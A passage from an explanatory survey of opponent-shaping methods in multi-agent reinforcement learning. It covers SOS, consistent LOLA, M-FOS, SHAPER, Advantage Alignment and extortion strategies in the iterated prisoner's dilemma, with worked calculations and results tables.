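Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), also by Letcher and colleagues, uses as much of LOLA's shaping term as it can without losing LookAhead's guarantees. Let ξ₀ be the LookAhead gradient of all the players together and χ their combined shaping terms. Every player then descends along

ξ₀ − pαχ

where p is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. At p = 0 this is LookAhead, and at p = 1 it is LOLA with both terms. A fixed value of p is no help, since any amount of shaping worth having can push the players away from a stable fixed point. SOS therefore recomputes p at every step, using two criteria.

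The first criterion keeps the update from turning against LookAhead. If −αχ points broadly the same way as ξ₀, the players can shape fully and p₁ is 1. Otherwise

p₁ = min{1, a‖ξ₀‖² / |⟨αχ, ξ₀⟩|}

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and a is a constant between 0 and 1. Shaping can then cancel at most a fraction a of the movement in LookAhead's direction.

The second criterion turns shaping off near a fixed point. It sets p₂ to ‖ξ‖² if ‖ξ‖, the length of the naive gradient, is below a threshold b, and to 1 otherwise. SOS uses the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

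Suppose two SOS players on the tandem start at x = y = 2/3, where the LOLA pair got stuck, with α = 0.1 and with a and b both 0.5. LookAhead gives each player a slope of 0.533 and the shaping term gives −0.533, so LOLA players don't move. The length of the naive gradient is 0.943, well above b, so the second criterion has no effect. The first criterion sets p to 0.5, which halves the shaping term. That leaves each player with a slope of 0.267, so x and y each fall by about 0.027, moving back toward x + y = 1. In the 300 runs of Letcher and colleagues, SOS losses averaged 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA.

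SOS has the same guarantees as LookAhead, under the same assumptions and for any choice of a and b. When α is small, SOS also can converge only to a fixed point of the game, whereas LOLA can settle where the players' own gradients are not zero. But the convergence guarantee is local, holding only within a region of unspecified size, and the fixed point is not guaranteed to be a good one.

That last limit matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where naive players settle into mutual defection. The second criterion switches shaping off near any fixed point, so it could keep SOS players at a bad one. Letcher and colleagues set b to only 0.1 in this game to avoid that. Across 300 runs, SOS players mostly learned tit-for-tat, and their policies and losses were almost identical to those of LOLA players.

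Letcher and colleagues also tested SOS on a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce artificial data and another learns to distinguish it from real data. The real data formed many separate clusters. Naive learning kept collapsing onto a few clusters and jumping between them. LookAhead eventually covered all the clusters, but very slowly. SOS and LOLA both covered them within 8,000 steps, but LOLA, unlike SOS, often drifted away afterwards.

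To compute p, a player needs the gradients of all the players, so it must know even more about the others than a LOLA player does. The theorems also assume that everyone follows the same rule. SOS is therefore better suited to a designer who trains all the players together than to a single player facing unknown opponents. The value of p also depends partly on how close everyone's training is to a fixed point, which is not part of any player's loss. The designer added this condition on the training process to the update rule, here to limit shaping.

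### Shapers that predict each other correctly

SOS limits the damage from LOLA's false assumption that the co-player is naive, but each player still makes that assumption. In the two-number game, two LOLA players that keep both terms settle at x = 0.1 and y = 0.09 when η = 0.1. Player 2 sets y below x because it expects x to fall by 0.01 at the next update, and player 1 expects y to rise by 0.001. Neither change happens, but the players never correct their predictions.

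An obvious remedy is the second-order LOLA of Foerster and colleagues, which assumes a LOLA co-player, and the idea can be repeated without end. If h₁ⁿ and h₂ⁿ are the two updates at order n, then the next order is

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]

and similarly for player 2. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. Each order is wrong about a co-player of the same order, but if the updates settle down as n grows, the error disappears. They don't always settle. On the tandem with α = 1 and x + y = 1, orders 0 to 3 tell each player to move by 0, 4, 12 and 28. Higher orders also need higher derivatives, which are costly to compute and hard to estimate from play.

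Willi and colleagues avoid the climb by asking directly for its end point. They call two update functions f₁ and f₂ consistent if, at all values of the parameters,

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)]

Each player then takes a gradient step on its own loss, evaluated after the other's update, and correctly predicts that update. Because f₂ depends on θ₁, the gradient in the first equation includes player 1's influence on player 2's learning. The same holds with the players swapped, so both still shape each other. When the higher orders and their derivatives converge, their limit satisfies these equations.

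The equations can be solved by hand for the two-number game, using returns instead of losses and η as both players' step size. The consistent updates are

f₁ = η[η(1 − η) − x]  and  f₂ = η[(1 − η)x − y + η²(1 − η)]

Both are zero at x = y = η(1 − η), which is 0.09 for η = 0.1. A single LOLA player facing a naive one chose 0.1. The consistent player 1 chooses slightly less because player 2 predicts that player 1's next update will reverse a fraction η of any rise in x. Raising x by one unit therefore raises player 2's update by only η(1 − η). Player 1 still accepts a small loss to keep y up, but both players' predictions are now correct.

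For games too complicated to solve by hand, Willi and colleagues proposed Consistent LOLA (COLA), which represents f₁ and f₂ with two neural networks. COLA draws random parameter settings for the two players, measures how far the two sides of each equation differ, and adjusts the networks to shrink the difference. This needs only second derivatives. Once the networks have learned to satisfy the equations, they are frozen and supply the updates while the players learn the game. COLA still requires knowing both players' losses and parameters, and training new networks for each game and step size.

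On the tandem, the networks satisfied the equations almost perfectly. The entries below are average squared mismatches between the two sides of the equations.

| α | LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 | 131,072 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 12.35 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.66 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.000002 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | below 10⁻¹³ | below 10⁻¹³ |

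Going to a higher order works well when steps are small, and COLA then finds nearly the same updates. With large steps, higher orders give worse results, and COLA is the only consistent method in the table.

### What consistency improves

Consistent players can learn with much larger steps. Willi and colleagues proved this for the game with losses xy and −xy. For any α above 1, both LOLA and SOS drive the players away from the equilibrium, however close to it they start. With α = 2, each round of LOLA or SOS multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by at least 13, while the consistent update multiplies it by about 0.06. Larger steps make the consistent update converge faster. In experiments with matching pennies, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge at a high step size, while COLA converged even faster than at a low one.

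In the ultimatum game, every method led to the unequal split when the steps were small. With large steps, only COLA reached the equal split every time. The pair still shares $10, but $3 moves from the proposer to the responder, whose threat to reject the unequal split now has more influence on the proposer's learning.

COLA's results in the prisoner's dilemma are less clear. With large steps, its players came close to the best possible total payoff, using a noisy policy that resembled tit-for-tat, whereas LOLA players learned tit-for-tat itself. With small steps, COLA's players defected. But the networks didn't solve the equations well in this game. With α = 0.03, their mismatch was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for plain LOLA, and with α = 1, COLA's mismatch was 1.06. These results are therefore weak evidence of how fully consistent players would behave.

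COLA players also learned to swerve in Chicken when the step size was high. SOS players crashed, and so did LOLA players that used a linear approximation of the objective. LOLA players that used the exact objective swerved. Chicken was the only game where Willi and colleagues found that this choice changed what the players learned. The choice probably doesn't fully explain the crashes, because Lu and colleagues write LOLA's update in its exact form and their players still crashed. Whether two LOLA players crash seems to depend on details that a builder could easily overlook.

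### Correct predictions do not remove the conflict

Before COLA, Letcher and others had suspected that LOLA players leave stable fixed points because they are wrong about each other. Willi and colleagues, who include Letcher, proved that this is not the reason. On the tandem with α = 1, one consistent pair of updates is

f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1)

Wherever x + y = 1, this update moves each player by −4, so it preserves none of the stable fixed points. They also proved that, for every step size, no consistent pair of linear updates on the tandem game preserves more than one of these points.

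The case α = 0.1 shows why. Their formula for the consistent updates has two solutions, and the one that the higher orders approach is roughly

f₁ = f₂ = 0.171 − 0.146(x + y)

The players settle at x + y = 1.171, with a loss of 0.2 each if they started from equal positions. That is less than half of what LOLA players lose, but two naive players would lose nothing. At this point, each player correctly predicts that the other will stay where it is. Each also correctly predicts that if it eased off by one unit, the other would push forward by 0.146, which would cancel the benefit, so both keep pedalling too hard.

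The harm in the tandem game therefore comes from shaping itself. LOLA's false assumption that its co-player is naive makes the harm worse, because a naive co-player would give way by 0.2 per unit, while a consistent one gives way by only 0.146. Correcting the assumption weakens the incentive to push but doesn't remove it. Willi and colleagues conclude that even consistent shapers behave arrogantly, and they call this a fundamental open problem.

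Competitive gradient descent, the method that Schäfer and Anandkumar introduced, is a useful comparison. At each step it approximates the game around the current parameters by one in which the two players' moves interact in the simplest possible way. It adds a penalty for large moves and has both players make the moves that form the Nash equilibrium of this simplified game. The result is

−α (I + αHₒ)⁻¹ ξ

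where I is the identity matrix and Hₒ is the part of H that describes how each player's gradient depends on the other player. Expanding the inverse as a series gives ever deeper levels of "what I think that they think". Schäfer and Anandkumar wrote that the first level coincides with LOLA and that the whole series would recover higher-order LOLA. If that were right, their formula would give consistent shaping in closed form, and nobody would need to train networks for it.

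Willi and colleagues proved this claim wrong. The first level of the series is LookAhead, and the later levels are higher-order LookAhead. At every level, each player predicts the other's step but ignores its own influence on that step. Since the formula multiplies ξ by a matrix, the update is zero wherever ξ is zero. Competitive gradient descent therefore preserves every fixed point, including x + y = 1 on the tandem. But its players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even with large steps. Two players neither fight over the tandem nor learn to reciprocate unless they try to influence each other's learning, no matter how many levels of prediction they use.

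Consistency also has a practical weakness, because the equations can have more than one solution, as they do on the tandem. COLA trains both networks together, so they belong to the same solution. Repeated training runs on the tandem and on matching pennies produced nearly the same networks. But two builders working separately might end up with networks from different solutions, and their players would then be wrong about each other again.

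### Training shapers against each other

Lu and colleagues avoid the regress in another way. Their learner, M-FOS, finds out by trial and error how changes to its own policy affect its reward over many rounds of the co-player's learning, so it needs no built-in model of how the co-player learns. When two such learners train together, neither has to start from an assumption about the other, because each learns from what the other does. This training can be unstable and depends heavily on where it starts, so Lu and colleagues first paired each M-FOS learner only with naive learners, then gradually replaced them with another M-FOS learner. The resulting pairs almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, with an average score of −1.01, and almost never crashed in Chicken, with an average score of −0.01.

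Whether two shapers harm each other seems to depend on which partners they trained with. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER only against naive learners, then had each play Chicken against a copy of itself. These two methods scored lowest of all those compared, because both players kept going straight. Lee and colleagues suggest that such shapers mainly learn to exploit.

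Lee and colleagues used machine search to find an update rule, with 40% of its initial training against copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule exploited a naive learner almost completely, but two copies cooperated in 93.4% of all rounds and 99.8% of the final ones. The rule also had the best score against its own copy in Chicken, a game that was not part of its training.

That protection did not extend to other shapers. When the rule played Chicken against M-FOS or SHAPER, both players mostly went straight and crashed. Its cooperation with copies of itself also doesn't show that a purely selfish shaper would learn not to harm its copies. When copies trained together, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of both players' returns, so training in those games weighted the co-player's payoff equally with the rule's own.

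## Shaping a whole course of learning without seeing inside the other player

LOLA and the methods built on it account for learning one update ahead, whereas M-FOS can account for learning a hundred updates ahead. Lu and colleagues treat the co-player's whole course of learning as a game in its own right and train M-FOS to play it.

### Learning as a game

Lu and colleagues point out that naive learning and LOLA are both functions that take the two players' current policies and return one player's next policy. People wrote those two functions by hand, whereas M-FOS searches for a better one.

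The search takes place in a meta-game, a game whose single step is a whole episode of the original game plus the co-player's update after it. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, its parts are:

| Part of the meta-game | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| State | Both players' policies in the last episode |
| Action | M-FOS's policy for the next episode |
| Reward | M-FOS's return in that episode |
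| Transition | The co-player's learning rule, which produces its next policy |

A neural network called the meta-policy chooses the action. Its training runs in a loop:

1. Draw random starting policies for both players.
2. Play an episode.
3. Let the co-player update its policy by its own rule, and let the meta-policy choose M-FOS's next policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 episodes.
5. Adjust the meta-policy to raise M-FOS's total return over those episodes, then start again with a new co-player.

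If π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ are the two policies in episode t, the quantity that training raises is

J = V₁(π₁⁰, π₂⁰) + V₁(π₁¹, π₂¹) + … + V₁(π₁ᵀ, π₂ᵀ)

LOLA's update has a term for steering the co-player, but M-FOS's objective, J, contains only its own returns. The co-player's learning rule affects J only by determining which policy M-FOS faces next. M-FOS learns to steer if steering turns out to increase those returns during training, so nobody can tell from the formula whether a trained M-FOS learner shapes its co-player, or how.

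For step 5, Lu and colleagues used two standard methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected, and limits how much each update changes the policy. Their genetic algorithm kept the best of 2,048 candidate networks, made new candidates by adding random noise to its weights, and repeated the process. Neither method differentiates through the co-player's learning, so the co-player could use any learning rule.

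In matrix games, M-FOS still takes as input the five probabilities that make up the co-player's last policy, along with its own. It doesn't need the co-player's payoffs or learning rule. Lee and colleagues measured how much access to the co-player's policy helps, using payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Their M-FOS learner earned 3.88 per round against a naive learner, which earned 1.08. A variant given only its own policy and the moves of the last 20-round match earned 3.13, while the naive learner earned 1.83.

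In the Coin Game, a policy is a neural network with too many weights for another network to output. M-FOS therefore uses two networks there. The meta-policy takes a batch of recorded play from the last episode as input and outputs a short list of numbers, called a conditioning vector. An inner network takes that vector as an extra input and plays the next episode. M-FOS observes the effects of the co-player's actions and, as Lee and colleagues note, both players' rewards, but not the co-player's policy.

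M-FOS needs a lot of training experience. For a single matrix game, Lee and colleagues trained it with 1,024 updates, each based on 4,096 co-players learning from scratch, or about 4.2 million courses of learning. A builder therefore has to be able to restart the co-player, or a good copy of it, millions of times. The Cooperative AI Foundation's post *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* lists this as an open problem for uses such as autonomous driving, where a bad training episode could kill someone.

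### What a longer horizon buys

The two-number game shows why looking further ahead matters. Player 1's return is y − x²/2, and a naive player 2 moves y by η(x − y) at each update. Suppose player 1 holds x fixed for k updates and counts only its return after the last one. The gap between y and x shrinks by a factor of 1 − η each time, so if y starts at y₀, after k updates it is

x − (1 − η)ᵏ(x − y₀)

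Raising x by one unit therefore raises the final y by 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ. The cost of x rises at rate x, so player 1 does best with

x = 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ

With η = 0.1, once y has caught up with x, the results are:

| Updates ahead (k) | x | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.439 | 0.212 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

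Player 1's best commitment is x = 1, because player 2 eventually matches any x that player 1 holds, and x − x²/2 is highest at 1. A LOLA player gets less than a fifth of the available return because it looks only one update ahead.

In the meta-game, a player wants the highest *total* return over a fixed number of rounds. The same formula gives its best x if k is the number of rounds still to come. Raising x by one unit now raises y by η in the next round, by η(1 − η) in the round after, and so on, which adds up to 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ. In the last round k is 0, so the best x is 0. A perfect player of this meta-game steers player 2 strongly at first and stops when player 2's learning can no longer increase its return, just as a player with only a player-level goal should. M-FOS might not do this in practice, because its inputs in matrix games don't include the number of rounds left.

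Player 2 also gains from player 1's foresight here, but only because player 2's payoff in this game happens to be higher when x is high. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with a long horizon can do well in ways that leave the co-player worse off.

### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered a family of strategies that let one player fix the ratio between the two players' gains, whatever the other does. They called the unfair strategies extortionate.

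With the payoffs used here, one such strategy cooperates with probability 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the extorter's own move first. Suppose the co-player always cooperates, so that only CC and DC occur. If c is the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates, then in the long run

c = 0.8c + 0.5(1 − c)

which gives c = 5/7. The extorter averages −0.71 and the co-player −1.57. Mutual defection would give each of them −2, so the extorter gains 1.29 and the co-player 0.43, a ratio of three to one.

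To see why the ratio holds against every co-player, take the extorter's probability of cooperating in the next round and subtract 1 if it cooperated in the last one. After CC, CD, DC and DD, the result is −0.2, −0.7, 0.5 and 0. Over a long game, these numbers must average zero, because the extorter's average probability of cooperating equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. But each number also equals

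0.1 × (extorter's gain − 3 × co-player's gain)

where both gains are measured from −2. After CD, for example, the extorter's gain is −1 and the co-player's is 2, which gives 0.1 × (−1 − 6) = −0.7. Since the average is zero, the extorter's average gain must be three times the co-player's.

For a general extortion factor χ, the four probabilities are

1 − φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(1 + 2χ), φ(χ + 2), 0

where φ can be any positive number up to 1/(1 + 2χ). The example has χ = 3 and φ = 0.1. Setting χ to 1 and φ to 1/3 gives tit-for-tat, the fair member of the family.

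A learner that cares only about its own payoff does better by giving in to extortion. It gets −1.79 if it cooperates at random half the time and −1.57 if it always cooperates. Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that followed the gradient of its own payoff against an extorter with a factor of 5. They plotted ten runs, which differed in how easily the co-player could change each of its probabilities of cooperating. In all ten, the extorter reached the highest score its strategy allows, but they did not prove that this always happens.

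The extorter in those runs never changed its strategy. Press and Dyson remark that a player facing such a learner can leave the strategy running unattended. A fixed list of four probabilities can therefore steer another player's training throughout, although it has no goals. Evidence that one player steered another's learning is not enough to show that it had a goal about that learning.

Extortion depends on the co-player adapting while the extorter does not. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) notes that two extorters hold each other to a gain of zero, since each fixes its own gain at a multiple greater than one of the other's, and both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero. Press and Dyson add that a co-player that knows the extorter might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, until it gets a better share.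 *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) reverses the roles and shows that a fixed "unbending" player can lead an adapting extorter towards fairness.

### M-FOS against other learners

M-FOS learned something very close to extortion, though nobody programmed it to. The entries below are average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma over 100 episodes, with M-FOS's payoff first and the co-player's second. M-MAML accounts for later learning when it chooses its starting policy, but then learns naively.

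| Co-player | M-FOS trained by PPO | M-FOS trained by the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |
| M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | not reported |

In their main comparison, Lu and colleagues report the result from the better of the two training methods for each pairing. In these results, M-FOS scores higher against all three other learners than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. Lee and colleagues reproduced the result against the naive learner almost exactly, with scores of −0.48 for M-FOS and −2.17 for its co-player.

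The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. It does worse because it changes its policy by only one gradient step per episode. M-FOS starts with tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often, then switches back and forth between defection and a policy resembling extortion. Each time M-FOS starts to defect, the learner is still cooperating and loses heavily. The learner begins to cooperate less, but M-FOS soon rewards cooperation again, and the learner starts cooperating more. In an idealised version, a player that always cooperates faces the extortion strategy above in one episode and pure defection in the next. It averages −2.29, and the other player averages −0.36.

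A constant extortion strategy cannot push either player's payoff below −2. It keeps the two players' gains over −2 in a fixed positive ratio, so the gains have the same sign. They cannot both be negative, because the two payoffs never add up to less than −4. To push the naive learner below −2, M-FOS has to keep changing its policy, and the learner has to respond slowly.

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a learner that does not lag, because it sees M-FOS's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply before the episode begins. M-FOS averaged −0.71 with a policy close to true extortion. Whatever the co-player did, the two payoffs fell near a straight line that favoured M-FOS. An extortion factor of 3 would earn the same average from a full cooperator, but that alone does not show which factor M-FOS had learned. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's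 post, some people punish an extorter in the hope of better terms, even when this lowers their own payoff. None of the learners that faced M-FOS did this, with the possible exception of M-FOS itself.

M-FOS learned to cooperate with LOLA when trained by PPO, but when trained by the genetic algorithm it exploited LOLA almost as badly as it exploited the naive learner. Both versions had the same objective and the same co-player, so the PPO-trained version could have gained just as much by exploiting LOLA, but it did not learn how. Someone who tested only that version could have wrongly concluded that the objective leads M-FOS to cooperate with LOLA.

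These scores also come from meta-policies trained against the co-player they were tested on. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS only on naive learners and then paired it with a version of LOLA, M-FOS earned 1.66 and LOLA earned 1.53, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 3. M-FOS had learned a strategy that worked on naive learners but not on LOLA.

In matching pennies, where the equilibrium gives both players zero, M-FOS won 0.20 per round from a naive learner and 0.19 from LOLA. M-FOS led the naive learner's policy through a cycle and stayed a step ahead of it, whereas LOLA against the same learner gradually settled at the equilibrium.

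Chicken was the exception. There, a long horizon was of little use to M-FOS against LOLA unless M-FOS could commit first. M-FOS earned 0.97 against a naive learner but −0.94 against LOLA, which earned 0.87. Both players begin with random policies. After its first update, LOLA drives straight ahead, so M-FOS must either swerve or crash. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its initial policy as well, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5.

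### Self-play and the Coin Game

When two M-FOS learners train together, each treats the other as part of its environment, so each is a naive learner in the meta-game. This makes their training unstable, so Lu and colleagues first trained each one against naive learners.

The schedule has one setting, λ, the probability that an M-FOS learner plays a naive learner instead of another M-FOS learner. λ falls slowly from 1 to 0. According to Lee and colleagues, the released code lowers λ by 0.0015 per update in the prisoner's dilemma, so naive learners disappear after about 667 of the 1,024 updates. The resulting pairs of M-FOS learners cooperated, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat.

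This cooperation depends on the schedule. When Lee and colleagues paired copies of M-FOS trained only on naive learners, the pairs ranked second to last of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma, slightly below pairs of naive learners. Learners trained on the schedule cooperated almost fully, but they were tested with the partner they had trained with. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's post, M-FOS's self-play implies that a world full of such learners would be "maximally pro-social". That conclusion is too strong unless the learners have also trained with one another, or someone shows that they cooperate with unfamiliar partners too.

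In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a naive PPO learner, which scored −24.62. When two M-FOS learners played each other, they scored 20.56 each, while two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. The PPO learner picked up a larger share of its own coins when it faced M-FOS, which suggests that M-FOS changed what the PPO learner learned. Using the original code, Lee and colleagues found a more lopsided result against the PPO learner, 70.9 to −75.0. Their self-play results were less reliable. Three runs scored 8.7, 14.4 and 22.4, and only the last reached their passing score of 15.4.

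### SHAPER

In larger games, M-FOS's inner network receives information about the co-player's past only through the conditioning vector. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) introduced SHAPER, which replaces the two networks with a single recurrent network that carries a hidden state from each step to the next as a kind of memory.

Khan and colleagues distinguish two things a shaper has to remember. "History" is what has happened in the current episode, which is all tit-for-tat needs. "Context" is how the co-player has changed over earlier episodes, which can reveal how fast it learns or whether it has stopped learning. SHAPER keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next and resets it only when a new co-player arrives, so the same memory can hold both. SHAPER has access only to its own observations, not to the co-player's policy.

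SHAPER trains by evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the network's weights and move the weights towards the changes that earned the most reward. As in M-FOS, the objective is the shaper's total return over the co-player's whole course of learning. For matrix games, SHAPER's network has 1,104 parameters and M-FOS's has 5,360, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023).

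In a prisoner's dilemma with episodes of 100 rounds, SHAPER earned −0.1 per round against a naive learner, which earned −2.8, close to the worst possible payoff of −3. M-FOS earned −0.6 and its co-player −2.3. The Good Shepherd, a shaping method whose policy stays fixed while the co-player learns, earned −1.0 and its co-player −1.3.

Khan and colleagues also froze the co-player's policy after two episodes to test how SHAPER responds when its co-player suddenly stops learning. SHAPER switched to the best reply, defecting against co-players whether they had stopped while cooperating or defecting. It earned −0.8, while a shaper without context earned −1.25 and kept trying to influence learning that had stopped. The LOLA formula has the same flaw in the two-number game. SHAPER's behaviour is good evidence that it steers the co-player's learning to increase its own return, at least in this game.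 It doesn't show that the network represents that learning, because a habit of testing what the co-player will tolerate could produce the same switch.

A harder test uses an eight-by-eight grid, where players see only part of their surroundings and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player catches the other in a beam, they play the prisoner's dilemma, and each player's mix of coins sets its probability of cooperating. Each entry below is the average return per episode against a naive learner.

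| Learner | Its own return | The naive learner's return |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| Naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Every shaper in the table left its naive co-player better off than another naive learner would have, and in two cases the co-player earned much more than the shaper. None of the shapers' objectives gave any weight to the co-player's return. A generous or extortionate result therefore doesn't prove that a shaper aimed to help or harm its co-player.

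SHAPER reached this result partly by controlling what its co-player could experience. In the first 20 episodes, it picked up nearly every coin, especially the "defect" coins. The co-player mostly found "cooperate" coins, earned rewards while holding them, and learned to prefer them. LOLA influences a co-player by changing which actions are rewarded, but here SHAPER also removed some options before the co-player could learn about them.

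Khan and colleagues found that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping. A well-trained player can take every coin before a beginner reaches any, so the beginner may score badly because it never gets a chance to learn. Past moves are also too easy to infer from the current positions. When both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has usually just gone for the other's coin. The Good Shepherd's policy has no memory, yet it scored 5.44 in the Coin Game, compared with SHAPER's 4.63. M-FOS's large margins in this game are therefore weaker evidence of long-term shaping than its results in matrix games.

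On the larger grid, shapers that had trained only on naive learners did reasonably well with copies of themselves. Two SHAPER players earned 16.48 each and two M-FOS players 16.25, about three times what naive pairs earn. When the two methods were paired with each other, SHAPER earned only 7.32 and M-FOS 5.08. Both methods crashed into their own copies when Lee and colleagues tested them in Chicken, so how two shapers treat each other depends on the game as well as on their training.

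In the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues' SHAPER fell slightly short of the standard they had set for it, but it met that standard in matching pennies. In their tournaments, it came third in the prisoner's dilemma and first in matching pennies and the Coin Game.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* points out that SHAPER depends on a recurrent network, because history enters through the network's inputs and context through its hidden state. Language models built on other kinds of network therefore cannot use SHAPER unchanged.

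## Shaping in larger games and by language models

LOLA depends on noisy second derivatives, and M-FOS needs to restart its co-players millions of times. Newer methods shape co-players more efficiently with more ordinary reinforcement learning, and researchers have applied them to games with raw pixel input and to language models.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in a quantity that many reinforcement learners already compute. The advantage of a move is the difference between the return a player can expect after that move and its average return from the same situation. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes a move more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If A¹ₜ and A²ₜ are the two players' advantages at step t, player 1 now uses

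A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …) A²ₜ

where β is a weight that the builder chooses. The bracket adds up player 1's own past advantages, with recent ones counting most. If play has gone better than usual for player 1, the bracket is positive and the extra term favours moves that help player 2. If play has gone badly, the extra term favours moves that hurt player 2.

This produces reciprocity between two beginners in the prisoner's dilemma who start by choosing every move with a coin toss. When player 1 cooperates, its average advantage is −0.5 and player 2's is 1. Player 1's average advantage in the previous round was 1 if player 2 cooperated and −1 if player 2 defected. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, player 1's modified advantage for cooperating is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31 after player 2 cooperates and −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31 after player 2 defects, so player 1 learns to return cooperation and punish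 defection. Without the extra term, both values would be −0.5 and player 1 would learn to always defect. The same happens here if β is below about 0.62, because the extra term is then too small to outweigh the −0.5.

The formula assumes that the co-player learns to maximise its own return and chooses each move b with probability proportional to exp(βQ²(b)), where Q²(b) is its expected return after that move. Player 1 can then influence which moves the co-player chooses by changing their expected returns.

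Advantage Alignment needs no second derivatives, unlike LOLA. LOLA models the co-player's response as a gradient step, and differentiating a gradient produces second derivatives. In Advantage Alignment the response depends on Q², an ordinary expected return, so player 1 needs only its first derivative. The standard policy-gradient formula estimates that derivative from the co-player's advantages in later rounds. Duque and colleagues simplify further by ignoring the constant that makes the co-player's probabilities add up to one. They also prove that, under a condition on how the policy is parameterised, LOLA's shaping term is a sum of products of the two players' advantages.

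Player 1 no longer needs the co-player's parameters or step size, but it needs the co-player's rewards to estimate A². In a negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public because otherwise their method would have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

Duque and colleagues also conclude that the method preserves Nash equilibria. This is easiest to see when neither player randomises, because every move they actually make then has an advantage of zero, so the extra term is zero too. The same holds for bad equilibria, so the method does not push two players out of mutual defection once they have completely settled on it.

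In the prisoner's dilemma, players trained with Advantage Alignment followed something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects could not exploit them. In the negotiation game, ordinary learners asked for as much of every item as they could and did badly against each other. Learners trained on the sum of both players' rewards did well together, but ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment avoided both problems, though training was unstable and the reported players come from the best point in each run.

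The largest test was Commons Harvest, where seven players see only their surroundings and eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Duque and colleagues tested each trained learner by placing five copies of it with two greedy players. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and a well-trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. Both scores come from the best of ten training runs, so a single run is likely to score lower.

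The weight β largely determined what the players learned in this game. At 0.5, most runs produced players that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, the players guarded their own bushes and attacked intruders, and this policy did best in the test. At 2, they ate only some of the apples on each bush, which gave the highest return for the group but let greedy players exploit them. The rewards were the same in all three cases, so no one could have predicted the players' behavior from the rewards alone.

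*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits all of them. In the original simulation, even very strong incentives for green investment hardly changed the outcome, so there was little conflict between private and common interests. The researchers created a conflict by making each dollar of mitigation 70 times as effective. Learners using Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those with green incentives, and reached the same final climate risk with less spending on mitigation.

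The seemingly simpler method of directly maximising the sum of all rewards worked with up to two companies and two investors but failed in larger groups, probably because each player's effect on the total became too hard to detect. Advantage Alignment continued to work in groups of up to ten.

Part of its success may have little to do with shaping. The learners compute advantages using a second network that predicts their returns. While the players are improving, these predictions lag behind the actual returns, so the average advantage is positive. The bracket in the formula is then also positive on average, and the extra term rewards helping the others whatever they have done. The effect fades as the predictions catch up, but by then it may have kept the players from settling into defection. Training was also centralised, with one network for all companies and another for all investors,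 so the experiment is better evidence of what a designer can achieve by training a whole population than of what a firm can achieve by training only its own agent.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

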